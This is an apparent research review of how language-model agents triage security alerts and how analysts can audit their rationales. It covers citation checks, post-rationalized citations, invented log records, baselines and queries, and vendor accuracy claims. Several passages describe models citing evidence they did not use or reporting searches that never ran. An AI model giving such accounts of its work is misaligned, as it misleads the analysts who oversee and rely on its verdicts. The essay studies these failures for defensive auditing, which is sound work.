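*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* tested four models on an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", along with an overview of the network alerts from the same half hour. Each model judged logs from an attack on a web server 100 times and logs from a quiet period 100 times. None of the 400 answers on the attack logs was "malicious". Most were "uncertain", which was reasonable given so little information. However, Gemma 3 answered "benign" in all 200 of its runs, often with an empty justification or one that contained no real analysis. The study does not otherwise assess the quality of the models' justifications across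 runs.

### A fixed workflow

The same study then tested a workflow with three model calls, each with its own prompt. The first call plans the investigation. It chooses up to four ready-made queries, may write one database query of its own, and must choose keywords for a search of the text logs. Software runs these searches. The second call summarizes the results and adds a confidence score, and the third gives the verdict. If the third call requests more data, the process runs once more.

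With this workflow, the models recognized the attack in 81% to 100% of runs. On the quiet logs, the share of correct verdicts ranged from 89% for Claude 3 Haiku to zero for GPT-5-mini, which answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs, even though it asked for a second round of data in 98 of them. Every run used the same two half-hour extracts, so the figures measure how consistently the workflow handled one attack but not how well it would handle others.

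Separate calls make it easier to find where an investigation went wrong, because the software saves the prompt and response of every step. But the verdict call receives only the summary, not the log records. If the summary omits an important record, the verdict can't reflect it, and any mistake in the summary can carry over into the rationale.

The study's sample verdict is more certain than its sample summary, which is a warning sign. The summary describes "potential credential abuse", with 286 failed logins from one address, and recommends further investigation. The verdict is "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9. Both samples list suspected scanning of the web server and give the same reason for it, word for word, but the confidence is 0.5 in the summary and 0.7 in the verdict. If the two samples come from the same run, the score rose without any new evidence.

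The address, 127.0.0.1, is also odd. Every computer uses it to refer to itself, so the failed logins appear to come from the server under attack. Perhaps the attacker was going through another program on that server, such as a web login page. The rationale doesn't explain this, and the summary lists 127.0.0.1 as an indicator of compromise, a trace that defenders can look for on other machines. It is useless for that because every machine has it. The researchers quote the 286 failed logins as an example of useful output. The count may well be correct, but the explanation leaves out what an analyst would need to trace the attack.

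The log of each run in this study also records the software's counts and the model's assessments in the same row. The software counted the queries that ran without an error and those that returned any results, and the model wrote the confidence score and the suspected attack techniques. An auditor would have to know which columns came from the software and which from the model.

### Several specialized agents

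*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay et al., 2025) divides the work among agents with different roles. One agent matches the alert to a type of investigation, such as one into a new user account or a PowerShell command. Others look up the evidence for it. A final agent combines the findings and writes the report, while an orchestrator manages the sequence. If any investigation calls for escalation, the whole alert goes to a person.

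The researchers tested CORTEX on investigations collected from working SOCs and compared it with a single model that had the same tools:

| Measure | Single model with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for alerts that need action (1 is best) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Searches per alert | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 44.6 seconds | 152.4 seconds |

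CORTEX made better decisions, but it used nearly six times as much text while running only slightly more than twice as many searches. Wei and colleagues attribute the extra text to messages between agents and longer search results. A reviewer who opens the full record therefore has much more to read, including the agents' discussion of the evidence.

Many of the verdicts follow explicit rules, which makes them easier to check. For suspicious file access in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, CORTEX escalates if the risk score is above 1,000. The report includes the score, so a reader can check the verdict against the rule.

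CORTEX has a stranger rule for PowerShell alerts, which it escalates only if the command is malicious and the user has administrator rights. A malicious command from an ordinary user would need no action. The paper's four labels for alerts that need no action are expected behavior, a faulty rule, faulty data and insufficient evidence, and none of them fits a command known to be malicious. The alert on WS-14 would also fall under this rule, and CORTEX could close it because the user wasn't an administrator. Its instructions for PowerShell alerts don't include a search for planned maintenance.

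One published example shows why the reasoning and the report need comparing. An encoded command had tried to make itself permanent on a machine. The agents' reasoning ends by saying that the alert needs action if the user is an administrator. The final report states as fact that an administrator ran the command. The printed reasoning shows no result from a lookup of the user, and the report has no field for one. In the other examples that depend on a user's record, the reasoning includes a lookup and its result. The agents may have looked up this user too, but the reader can't confirm it, and the verdict depended on it.

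Wei and colleagues name three possible measures of an investigation's quality: whether each step was accurate, whether the agent used the tools the procedure called for, and whether its claims were consistent with the evidence. They report no results for any of the three. Their claim that CORTEX improves the quality of investigations is based on its verdicts.

### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning takes time to generate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, try to keep only the steps that matter to the decision. To build training data for their system, AIDR, they have a model explain each alert in 10 to 15 steps, and then score every step $r_j$ by

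$$\mathrm{Rel}(r_j; y) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_{r_j}} \log P(y \mid r^{\text{full}}) \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $y$ is the correct label for the alert, $r^{\text{full}}$ is the full explanation, and $e_{r_j}$ is the set of numbers that represent the words of step $r_j$ inside the model. The score is high if a small change in those numbers would greatly change the probability of the correct label. An algorithm then picks the steps with the highest score per token until it uses up a set budget. Usually three to five steps remain, and the researchers train smaller models to write explanations of that length.

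The score used to select steps measures the size of a step's effect on the label but not its direction, so a step that counts against the label can score as high as one that supports it. The scores also come from the model that helped build the training data. When AIDR later triages a new alert, another model writes a short explanation from scratch, and nobody scores its steps. For WS-14, the step "the change calendar has no entry for tonight" might have little effect on the label and drop out of a training example, even though an analyst would miss it more than any other step.

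AIDR graded the risk of alerts correctly in 94.2% of cases, against 90.1% for a model that wrote long reasoning. AIDR also uses separate models for different kinds of attack, and when Zhao and colleagues replaced these with a single model, accuracy fell to 88.5%. The specialized models therefore seem to account for the gain, and AIDR's shorter reasoning on its own may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

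AIDR took an average of 2.31 seconds per alert, compared with 3.89 for long reasoning. Both are far below the usual SOC time limit of one to five minutes given in the paper, so the difference matters mainly for large volumes of alerts. The paper's abstract lists a 68% reduction in text, but in the results AIDR used 71% as much text as long reasoning, a reduction of only 29%. A long explanation has about 210 tokens, so a 29% reduction means roughly 60 fewer tokens.

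Zhao and colleagues also state that short lists make analysts more confident and reduce their mental effort, but they didn't test this on analysts. Greater confidence would help only if the verdicts that analysts accepted were right.

### What commercial products show the analyst

The product descriptions in the sources below are vendors' own claims, not test results. Vendors also use "reasoning" to mean anything from a list of searches to a paragraph written for the reader.

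The card that Microsoft places beside an incident highlights "key pieces of incriminating evidence", which suits a real attack, but a reviewer checking a false positive needs the evidence that the activity was legitimate. Microsoft doesn't mention a confidence score in its description of the card. A link on the card opens the steps the agent took. For phishing reports, Microsoft describes each step as an expandable card with the signals, evidence and logic involved. Microsoft also says its audit logs record all of the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions.

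If an analyst corrects a verdict by Microsoft's agent on an email alert and explains why, the agent can turn the explanation into a lesson and use it as supporting evidence in similar cases. A later verdict may depend on that analyst's feedback as well as on the message. A separate page lists each lesson with the original feedback and the name of the person who gave it, so a reviewer can trace the lesson to its source.

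The investigation timeline in Google Cloud's product starts with a quick assessment, and the agent stops there if it classifies the alert as low risk. The alerts it dismisses most readily may therefore have the shortest evidence trails. Elastic's own security team closes obvious false positives with fixed queries before they reach a language model, so the query explains the dismissal and no rationale from a model is needed.

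An analyst can also run Google's agent again on the same alert, and the product lists each investigation separately. Keeping both is useful because a second run may reach a different verdict or give different reasons for the same one. Google also offers audit logs, which an administrator has to turn on. The operations listed in its instructions are starting an investigation and retrieving one. These entries can show that somebody opened an investigation, but they don't replace the evidence in the timeline.

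CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* lists four outputs for each alert: a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. The company claims that every answer "traces back to the data behind it". It also advertises a decision accuracy above 98%, which a footnote defines as agreement with CrowdStrike's analysts, so an agent that repeated those analysts' mistakes would score well. The figure covers only decisions, so the explanations could be wrong far more than 2% of the time.

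Corelight, which sells network monitoring, makes the broadest claim. Help Net Security's *Corelight’s Agentic Triage turns SOC alerts into evidence-backed investigations* reports that Corelight's product shows every playbook step, query and piece of evidence behind a conclusion. The playbooks are investigation procedures experts wrote in advance, so an analyst could compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Corelight's *Agentic Triage* adds that analysts receive queries they can edit, which would let them widen a search that was too narrow. Corelight can also send each verdict to the customer's SIEM with its "reasoning chain", which could mean the playbook steps, the model's own reasoning or the finished rationale.

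Prophet Security, a smaller vendor, similarly promises in Help Net Security's *How to evaluate AI SOC platforms and where Prophet AI leads* that every finding has a citation to its exact source and that analysts can view the query that produced the finding.

If these claims are accurate, they cover only the searches an agent ran, not the searches it should have run or the alerts it never looked at. Corelight's agent examines at most ten machines or other entities a day, chosen by risk, and the rest get no such trail. Corelight's manual, *Investigate threats using Agentic Triage*, is more cautious than the advertising. It warns that the findings may contain errors or omissions, and tells users to check them against the raw evidence before acting.

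## Tying claims to log records and queries

Corelight advises checking findings against the raw evidence, but analysts can do this only if they can find the evidence for each claim. Triage agents cite evidence in several forms, and ordinary code can check some of those citations. It is harder to check whether a record supports a claim, and harder still to find out whether the model used that record.

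### Forms of citation

A citation can give an event identifier, quote the record, name a field and its value, or link to a query. For the connection in record r2 of the WS-14 alert, the four forms might look like this:

| Form | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | r2 | The reader has to know which record r2 stands for |
| Verbatim quotation | "dst=203.0.113.20" | Many records may contain the same text |
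| Field and value | Destination address: 203.0.113.20 | It leaves out the rest of the record |
| Link that reruns the query | Search for outbound connections from WS-14 | The search may return other records later |

An agent can combine these forms. An identifier with a quotation works well, because a mismatch between the two exposes an error.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives the instructions for an agent that cites events by identifier. The agent returns a verdict, a confidence score, a list of event identifiers and a summary of at most two sentences. The list covers the whole answer, so a reader can't tell which event supports which claim. If the agent listed r1, r2 and r3 for WS-14, any of them could be its evidence for scheduled maintenance. The system closes an alert with a benign verdict if the confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter setup,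 so it may be that nobody checks which event supports the claim.

This agent also receives only the last 25 events behind an alert, with the body of each event cut to 400 characters. Encoded PowerShell commands are often longer than that, so the model may cite a record after receiving only the start of the command, while a reviewer who opens the same record sees the full command. The evidence trail needs to include both the text the model received and a pointer to the full record.

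Citations can also be in the wrong place. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about how long a character named Gabby was in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", but none on "three months", the part that answers the question. A rationale for WS-14 could similarly cite r1 for the encoded command and r3 for the logon, but nothing for the maintenance claim. Every citation would be correct. A checker therefore has to start from a list of the claims, or it will miss the ones without citations.

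### Five checks on the WS-14 rationale

Suppose the rationale for WS-14 reads, "The parent process was 'mgmt-agent.exe' (r1), and the command was part of scheduled maintenance (q4)." A checker can run the following checks on each cited claim, from weakest to strongest, and send the claim to a person as soon as it fails one.

1. **Does the cited record exist?** Software compares the identifier with those it issued during the run. A citation of r9 would fail because the run produced only r1, r2, r3 and q4.
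2. **Does the quotation match exactly?** Software looks for the quoted text in the records that the run retrieved. It should compare whole values, because a plain text search would find the wrong address 203.0.113.2 inside 203.0.113.20.
3. **Does the identifier refer to that record?** Software looks up the binding, which is the stored link between an identifier and a record. Short labels such as r1 often apply to one run only. If the agent runs again and searches for logons first, r1 may be the logon.
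4. **Does the record support the claim?** Someone or something has to compare the meaning of the two.
5. **Do the cited records together justify the verdict?** This check also has to consider what else could have produced the same records.

The results for WS-14 are as follows, assuming that the run stored its bindings.

| Check | Parent process, citing r1 | Scheduled maintenance, citing q4 | Who can do it |
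|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record exists | Pass | Pass | Code |
| 2. Quotation matches | Pass | Nothing quoted | Code |
| 3. Identifier refers to the record | Pass | Pass | Code |
| 4. Record supports the claim | Pass | Fail: q4 returned no results | Code for simple comparisons, otherwise a person or a second model |
| 5. Records justify the verdict | Fail | Fail | A person or a second model, or code if there is an explicit rule |

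The maintenance claim fails only the fourth check. A vendor that ran just the first three would pass this rationale and could still truthfully advertise that it verifies every citation, so buyers should ask which checks a product runs.

The fifth check would fail even if the agent dropped the maintenance claim, because r1 would look the same if an intruder controlled the management server. The verdict on this evidence should be "undecided".

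Code can do part of the fourth check if the agent states its claims as fields and values. Checking "The parent process was mgmt-agent.exe" means comparing two strings, and checking "WS-14 made 300 connections" means counting connections. Wallat and colleagues note that researchers usually check free text with a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Code can also do the fifth check when the verdict follows a written rule, such as CORTEX's rule to escalate file access with a risk score above 1,000.

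A second model can attempt the rest. In Tsegai and colleagues' triage agent, AIDA, one model proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third, the judge, compares both with the collected evidence. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no correct ones. This is good evidence that a separate review can improve verdicts, but it doesn't measure how often the cited records justified them.

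A second model's judgment needs checking too. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes a system that checks proposed responses to security incidents against an organization's policies. Its designers chose a rule engine over a language model because a model's decisions can vary between runs and would themselves need an audit. The rule engine gives the same result for the same input, lists each violation it finds, and doesn't change when a provider updates its model. But it can check only what somebody has written as a rule. In triage, it makes sense to leave the first three checks to code and the last two to analysts.

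### Correct guesses about missing bindings

A reader can often guess which record a label refers to, so the third check may seem like a formality. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when the bindings are missing. They used saved runs of agents doing tasks such as paying a bill in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to explain it and list the labels of the inputs it was based on. The setting isn't a SOC, but the saved runs, like triage records, contain a tool log, explanations and citations.

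The researchers started with 96 runs and kept the 64 with an action whose details they could trace, such as a payment to a particular account. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the records of each case and answered three questions:

1. Does the value, such as the account number, occur in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records does the agent's citation refer to?

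In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3". A table saved with the run shows that in-3 was the bill. Without this table, a reader can still find the account number in the bill but can't establish from the records that in-3 refers to the bill, so the justified answer to the third question is that the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet correctly named the bill both with and without the table, but the records supported its answer only when it had the table.

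The third question depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the agent had left out its list of inputs, or the records showed without the table that no source qualified. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Answer to the third question | Luna, no table | Luna, table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to decide | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Supported answer | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
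| Unsupported claim | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Unsupported claim that matched the full record | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The last row counts part of the row above it. Luna's remaining two answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them matched the full record. Sonnet also found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so poor reading doesn't explain the unsupported claims. They were unsupported because Sonnet said which record the citation meant when the evidence it had wasn't enough to establish that.

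A reviewer without the table can't tell which 22 of the 26 guesses are correct. Guesses tend to be correct when the agent cited the obvious record, but an auditor most needs the binding when the agent cited a different one, which makes the obvious guess wrong. For example, if the WS-14 rationale cited r3, the logon, as evidence of the parent process, a reader who assumed that r3 was the process record would miss the mistake.

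Adding the table affected whether the evidence justified the answers far more than whether the answers matched the full record. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet's matching answers rose from 46 to 49, and Luna's from 43 to 49. Answers justified by the supplied evidence, including justified refusals to decide, rose from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. An evaluation that only compared answers with the full record would have missed most of this improvement.

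Asking a second model would not have solved the problem. In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet made the same unsupported claim, which happened to be correct, and their agreement could have persuaded a reviewer that the evidence was there. Yun and colleagues also tried replacing labels such as in-3 with random ones, which might have discouraged guessing. In the 28 cases, this reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

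In another experiment on the same cases, the models guessed more often when they had the agent's explanation. With only the tool log, both correctly declined to answer the third question in all 64 cases. When the researchers added the explanation and the citations, but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. The explanation also didn't help them find the records that contained the value. Luna's score on that question fell from 60 to 55, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63.

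Each model still gave 15 wrong answers in the 64 cases when it had the table with the original labels. The runs with random labels brought the total across models to 58. In 26 of these, the model named an extra record, and in 21 it declined to answer although the evidence was sufficient. The extra records were all real, so checking that cited records exist would have caught none of these errors.

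A short program that matched text and looked up labels in the table made no mistakes, and it declined to answer whenever the necessary binding was missing. Its perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers had derived the correct answers by similar mechanical rules, but it does show that this task doesn't need a language model.

The study can't show how often commercial products lose their bindings, because the researchers removed the table on purpose. The cases came from only 13 banking tasks, and both models answered once per condition with reasoning turned off. They might guess less often with it on. No human investigators took part. Still, the remedy takes little effort, since a product that exports a rationale to a ticket can export the table with it.

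### When a linked query returns something else

A link that reruns a query can return different results later because it stores only the query, even though it seems to avoid the trouble with labels by giving the reader the records directly.

A search can miss recent logs because they take time to become searchable. According to Google's *Timestamp definitions*, the original text of a log becomes searchable within seconds to a few minutes of reaching Google's security platform, while the converted record usually takes 2 to 15 minutes. If the agent searched the converted records for WS-14's connections at 02:14, it could have missed a connection from 02:13 that a reviewer finds by opening the same link at 09:00. The reviewer might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored this connection.

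Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* warns that Microsoft may release a log minutes or hours after the activity, or update the same record later. After an update, an exact quotation could stop matching its record even though the agent copied it correctly. Delays also affect the rules that raise alerts. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the last five minutes, which can miss an event that arrives too late.

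Relative time windows cause a simpler problem. A search for the last hour covers 01:14 to 02:14 when the agent runs it, but 08:00 to 09:00 when the reviewer opens the link. The reviewer gets none of the cited records and may suspect that the agent made them up. The query also has to specify which timestamp it filters on. In a discussion on Microsoft's community site, readers compare filtering by the time an event happened with filtering by the time it entered the system. The two can select different records when logs arrive late.

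Log retention can also limit how long a link to a record works. For one of its cheaper storage plans, Microsoft offers ordinary searches for 30 days and then moves the data to long-term storage for up to 12 years, where analysts have to run a separate job to extract records. A link opened on day 31 may return nothing even though the record still exists. After the retention period ends, the record is gone.

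Permissions and result limits can also change what a reader gets from the same query. An agent may search with an account that covers the whole company, while the reviewer has access to only one department. If 300 connections match but the software returns five, a second run may return a different five unless the query fixes their order.

The remedy is to store the result with the query. An entry for the search that produced r2 could look like this:

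```json
{
  "label": "r2",
  "siem_record": "evt-58213",
  "query": "outbound connections from WS-14",
  "from": "2026-09-30T20:00:00Z",
  "to": "2026-10-01T02:14:00Z",
  "run_at": "2026-10-01T02:14:20Z",
  "run_as": "triage-agent",
  "rows_matched": 300,
  "rows_returned": 5,
  "result": "the five rows as the model received them",
  "checksum": "a value computed from those rows"
}
```

The first two lines tie the claim to the log records. Fixed start and end times replace "the last hour", and the account name and row counts let a reviewer recognize when permissions or limits caused a difference in the results. A checksum, a short value that changes if anyone alters the data, can show that the stored rows are still the original ones, provided that nobody can replace the checksum too. It can't recover rows that were never stored.

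Scientists have the same problem when they cite a database that keeps changing. The Research Data Alliance (RDA, 2025), an international organization that promotes data sharing, recommends keeping earlier versions of changed data and recording when each change became visible. It also recommends storing every cited query with its time and a checksum of the result. If the same query later returns a different result, the RDA recommends giving it a new identifier, so that an old citation doesn't silently point to new data.

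RDA also describes rerunning a query with either the original time, to recover the old data, or the current time, to include later corrections. A SOC can use both. The stored result shows what the agent had when it closed the WS-14 alert, which helps in judging the decision. A fresh search shows whether a log that arrived late now contradicts the verdict, which matters more if an intruder is still on the machine.

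The outcome of the five checks should be recorded with the same care. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends linking an audit finding to the exact records checked, the version of the policy, and the model or prompt used. A later reviewer can then tell whether a claim passed under the rules of the time or under newer ones. A signed rationale can still be wrong because, according to the paper, a digital signature establishes only that a particular key or identity signed the record.

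### Citations the model did not use

A citation can pass all five checks and still mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. A reviewer can check the first two conditions against the stored records, but not the third, which concerns what happened inside the model.

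They call one way of failing the third condition post-rationalization. The model answers from what it learned in training, then looks for a document that seems to fit. The same can happen with legal sources. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. It can also invent a citation even when its verdict follows the real authority.

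Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization with Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer questions from supplied documents. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each and noted which phrases it cited. Then they added a cited phrase to a different passage and asked again. The model shouldn't cite a passage just because a few stray words were added to it. One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage along with the two it had cited before.

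| Where the phrase went | Cited afterward |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

These totals leave out cases where the new answer no longer contained the phrase. Including them lowers the 57% to 39% (273 of 702). When the model received only the altered passage, it reproduced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time, so the planted words may have helped it answer in some cases, and a few of these citations may have been genuine.

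*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model and a comparison run without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan took four words from the model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Their model had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so citing the altered passage meant dropping the original citation. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

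Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible interpretation of the result. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after the change the cited passage did contain the words. The model may have been following instructions in some of these cases. Khan and Bhuyan didn't examine the individual cases to find out.

Neither study used security logs, but this kind of citation is easy to produce from them. The same machine name, account or address can appear in thousands of records, so a model that cites by matching words will nearly always find a match. A reviewer who opens the record will see the expected value and have no reason to doubt the citation.

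Training a model to give correct answers may not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the base model, and one did worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. CrowdStrike's training also rewarded correct answers, so it may not have improved citation faithfulness either.

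An analyst can use r1 to check whether the management agent launched the command on WS-14, even if the triage agent ignored that record. But an engineer can't rely on r1 to predict when the triage agent will fail, because an agent that ignored r1 could give the same verdict without it and cite another record.

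## Fabricated and misquoted log evidence

A citation that the model ignored still points to a real record, but some rationales report evidence that the logs don't contain or misstate a real record's contents. Researchers tend to call all of these errors hallucinations. They need different checks, though, and a published error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which errors the study counted.

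### Six errors on the WS-14 alert

The run on WS-14 produced three records and one empty search. Each rationale below contains one error about these results. The last column shows the first of the five citation checks that would catch it.

| Error | What the rationale reports | What the run contains | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | "Change ticket r5 approved the patching" | No r5 | 1: the record exists |
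| Changed value | "Connection to 203.0.113.2" (r2) | r2 has 203.0.113.20 | 2: the quotation matches |
| Wrong host or time | "User logon at 02:13" (r3) | 02:13 is the time of r1, and the logon was at 01:58 | 3: the identifier refers to that record |
| Query never run | "A search of antivirus alerts found nothing" (q5) | No q5 | 1: the record exists |
| Invented baseline | "WS-14 often runs encoded commands at night" (r1) | r1 covers one night | 4: the record supports the claim |
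| Misread value | "Connection to an internal server, 203.0.113.20" (r2) | The address is right, but it is outside the network | 4: the record supports the claim |

The table applies when every claim has a citation. Even without citations, software can catch a reported search that never ran by comparing the searches in the rationale with the tool log.

Invented baselines are a particular concern when an agent dismisses an alert, because "this user often does this" is a common reason for treating an unusual event as harmless. To support "often", the agent would have to search the logs from earlier nights and report how many show the same activity, such as 22 of the last 30. A SOC could require such a count whenever a rationale calls something usual or normal.

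A misread value differs from fabricated evidence because the log does contain it. A reviewer who opens r2 will find the same address that appears in the rationale, and will notice the mistake only if they know which addresses belong to the company. Even a record that is quoted and read correctly can mislead if an intruder could have written its content.

### Early examples from network traffic

Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2024) took an early look at such errors in *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3 summaries of network flows and asked whether each flow was malicious. Neither model did much better than chance. The researchers then read sample explanations from Llama 3 for both correct and incorrect verdicts of each kind, malicious and benign. They describe this as a first exploration and give no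 error rates.

Llama 3 recognized one network flow as an ordinary DNS lookup from its protocol, port and packet sizes, which it reported correctly. But it also placed the source address in China and the destination in the United States, when the source was in Japan and the destination belonged to the University of New South Wales in Australia. A flow record lists addresses but no countries, so the model had added the locations itself.

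In another explanation, Llama 3 misread a protocol number that was in the record. It took protocol 139 for NetBIOS, an old Windows networking service that uses port 139, but protocol 139 is unrelated to NetBIOS.

The researchers may have made a similar mistake. They fault the model for reading application protocol 7 as HTTP and say the code means the Internet Printing Protocol, but they also credit the model with correctly recognizing the same flow as typical HTTP traffic. Both judgments can't easily be right, which suggests that people also find it hard to grade misread codes.

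Houssel and colleagues found that the explanations were convincing and mostly consistent with the recorded values, but that their logic and the facts they added were often wrong. A reader who judged the model by its explanations would have greatly overrated its verdicts.

### Error rates in eX-NIDS

A year later, much the same team measured the problem in *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025). They told the model that a detector had flagged a flow as malicious and asked it to explain why, citing specific values. They tested GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 50 malicious flows from a public dataset.

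Each model explained every flow twice, once with a basic prompt and once with an augmented prompt. The basic prompt contained only the instructions and the flow record. The augmented prompt added field definitions, protocol names, and information about the addresses, such as their location, reputation and earlier connections. Two experts then graded the explanations on three measures, and a single error was enough to fail a measure.

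| Model and prompt | Recorded fields used correctly | No invented or false facts | Every argument valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, basic | 84% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3, augmented | 100% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-4, basic | 96% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-4, augmented | 100% | 92% | 80% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 misused a recorded field in only 2 of 50 explanations, and Llama 3 did so in 8. But 30 of GPT-4's 50 explanations contained at least one invalid argument, and an automatic comparison of quoted values with the record would have passed nearly all of those 30.

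Houssel and colleagues sort the errors into three classes:

- **Values that differ from the prompt or don't occur in it.** They call these hallucinations. Their examples include an explanation that treats packet lifetimes of 254 and 255 as signs of an attack.
- **Fields used inconsistently with their meaning.** Llama 3 took a field that counts packets between 256 and 512 bytes as evidence of an attempt to evade inspection.
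- **Misread values.** Llama 3 called source port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely pick such high numbers for outgoing connections.

The middle column of the table counts both invented evidence, such as a made-up address, and errors such as a wrong sum or a wrong conversion from milliseconds to minutes, so it can't be read as a fabrication rate.

A sample flow in the paper shows how a value can pass a check and still mislead. Under both prompts, GPT-4 cited the flow's recorded duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds as a sign of a long-lasting connection, and with the augmented prompt it correctly converted this to over 71 minutes. However, the same record gives a duration of 47 for each direction and shows 1,247 bytes sent at an average of 200,000 bits per second, which would take about 50 milliseconds. A 32-bit microsecond counter resets to zero after 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more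 than the recorded duration. The connection therefore probably lasted 47 milliseconds and was recorded as 71 minutes because the counter reset.

The paper praises the augmented explanation for understanding the fields, and its grading rules treat 71 minutes as the correct conversion of a nearly identical number. A reviewer who checked only the quotation and the arithmetic would have agreed. To notice the fault, the reviewer would have to compare the quoted field with the others in the record.

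With the basic prompt, GPT-4 also misread the flow's TCP flags, which mark stages of a connection. The recorded value, 27, combines all the flags seen during the flow, and a whole connection normally includes both opening and closing flags. GPT-4 treated them as if they had occurred in one packet, which would be suspicious.

The augmented prompt helped a lot, but it added several kinds of information at once, so the study doesn't show which mattered. The researchers report no measure of agreement between the two experts, and the sample of 50 flows is small. All the flows were malicious, so the results don't cover explanations of benign verdicts, which a SOC relies on when it dismisses an alert.

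### Explanations of correctly detected attacks

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark that covers logs from individual computers. It has 51 scenarios built from Windows and Linux activity, some with attacks and some without. The paper tests GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four tasks: deciding whether an alert was real, and looking for ways an attacker had kept access to a machine (persistence), moved to another machine (lateral movement) or taken data out (exfiltration).

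When a model correctly found an attack, the researchers scored its explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a paragraph on what had happened, based on the recorded attack steps and a description of the attack technique. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the explanation from 1 to 5 against that paragraph. The researchers instructed it to reward mentions of relevant behavior and details such as the names of malicious files, and to deduct points for contradictions and irrelevant details about harmless activity.

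| Task | Average score | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an alert is real | 3.79 | 3.34 to 4.27 |
| Lateral movement | 4.64 | 4.00 to 5.00 |
| Persistence | 4.42 | 4.00 to 5.00 |
| Exfiltration | 4.23 | 3.67 to 5.00 |

Triage had the lowest average. Some high averages come from very few explanations. GPT-5 averaged a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement, but in the preprocessed logs it found only 1 of 5 such attacks in one dataset and 1 of 19 in the other.

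Two of the researchers checked the scoring by rating 30 explanations themselves. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with each other was 0.409, and the judge model's agreement with their consensus was 0.575. In both comparisons, the scores were within one point of each other in 93.3% of cases, but this overstates the agreement because most of the scale's upper half lies within one point of a 4. The judge was 0.2 points stricter than the researchers on average. Given these results, a difference such as 4.23 versus 4.42 means little.

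The scores give little information about fabrication because the judge compared the explanation with a description of the attack, not with the log. It could miss an invented record that fit the attack, and it could also deduct points for a real record that the description didn't mention.

Scoring only the explanations for correct detections also leaves out the explanations most likely to cause harm. On the triage task in the harder dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log malicious. It gave an explanation for each of those verdicts, but the averages include none of them.

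### Incident summaries

Language models also write summaries of whole incidents, which are longer than triage rationales and draw on more sources. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues studied these summaries in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). According to *DeepFaith* (2026), which proposes a way to ground incident reports in evidence, their study showed that fully automatic summaries often leave out key details and introduce factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when a person helped write them.

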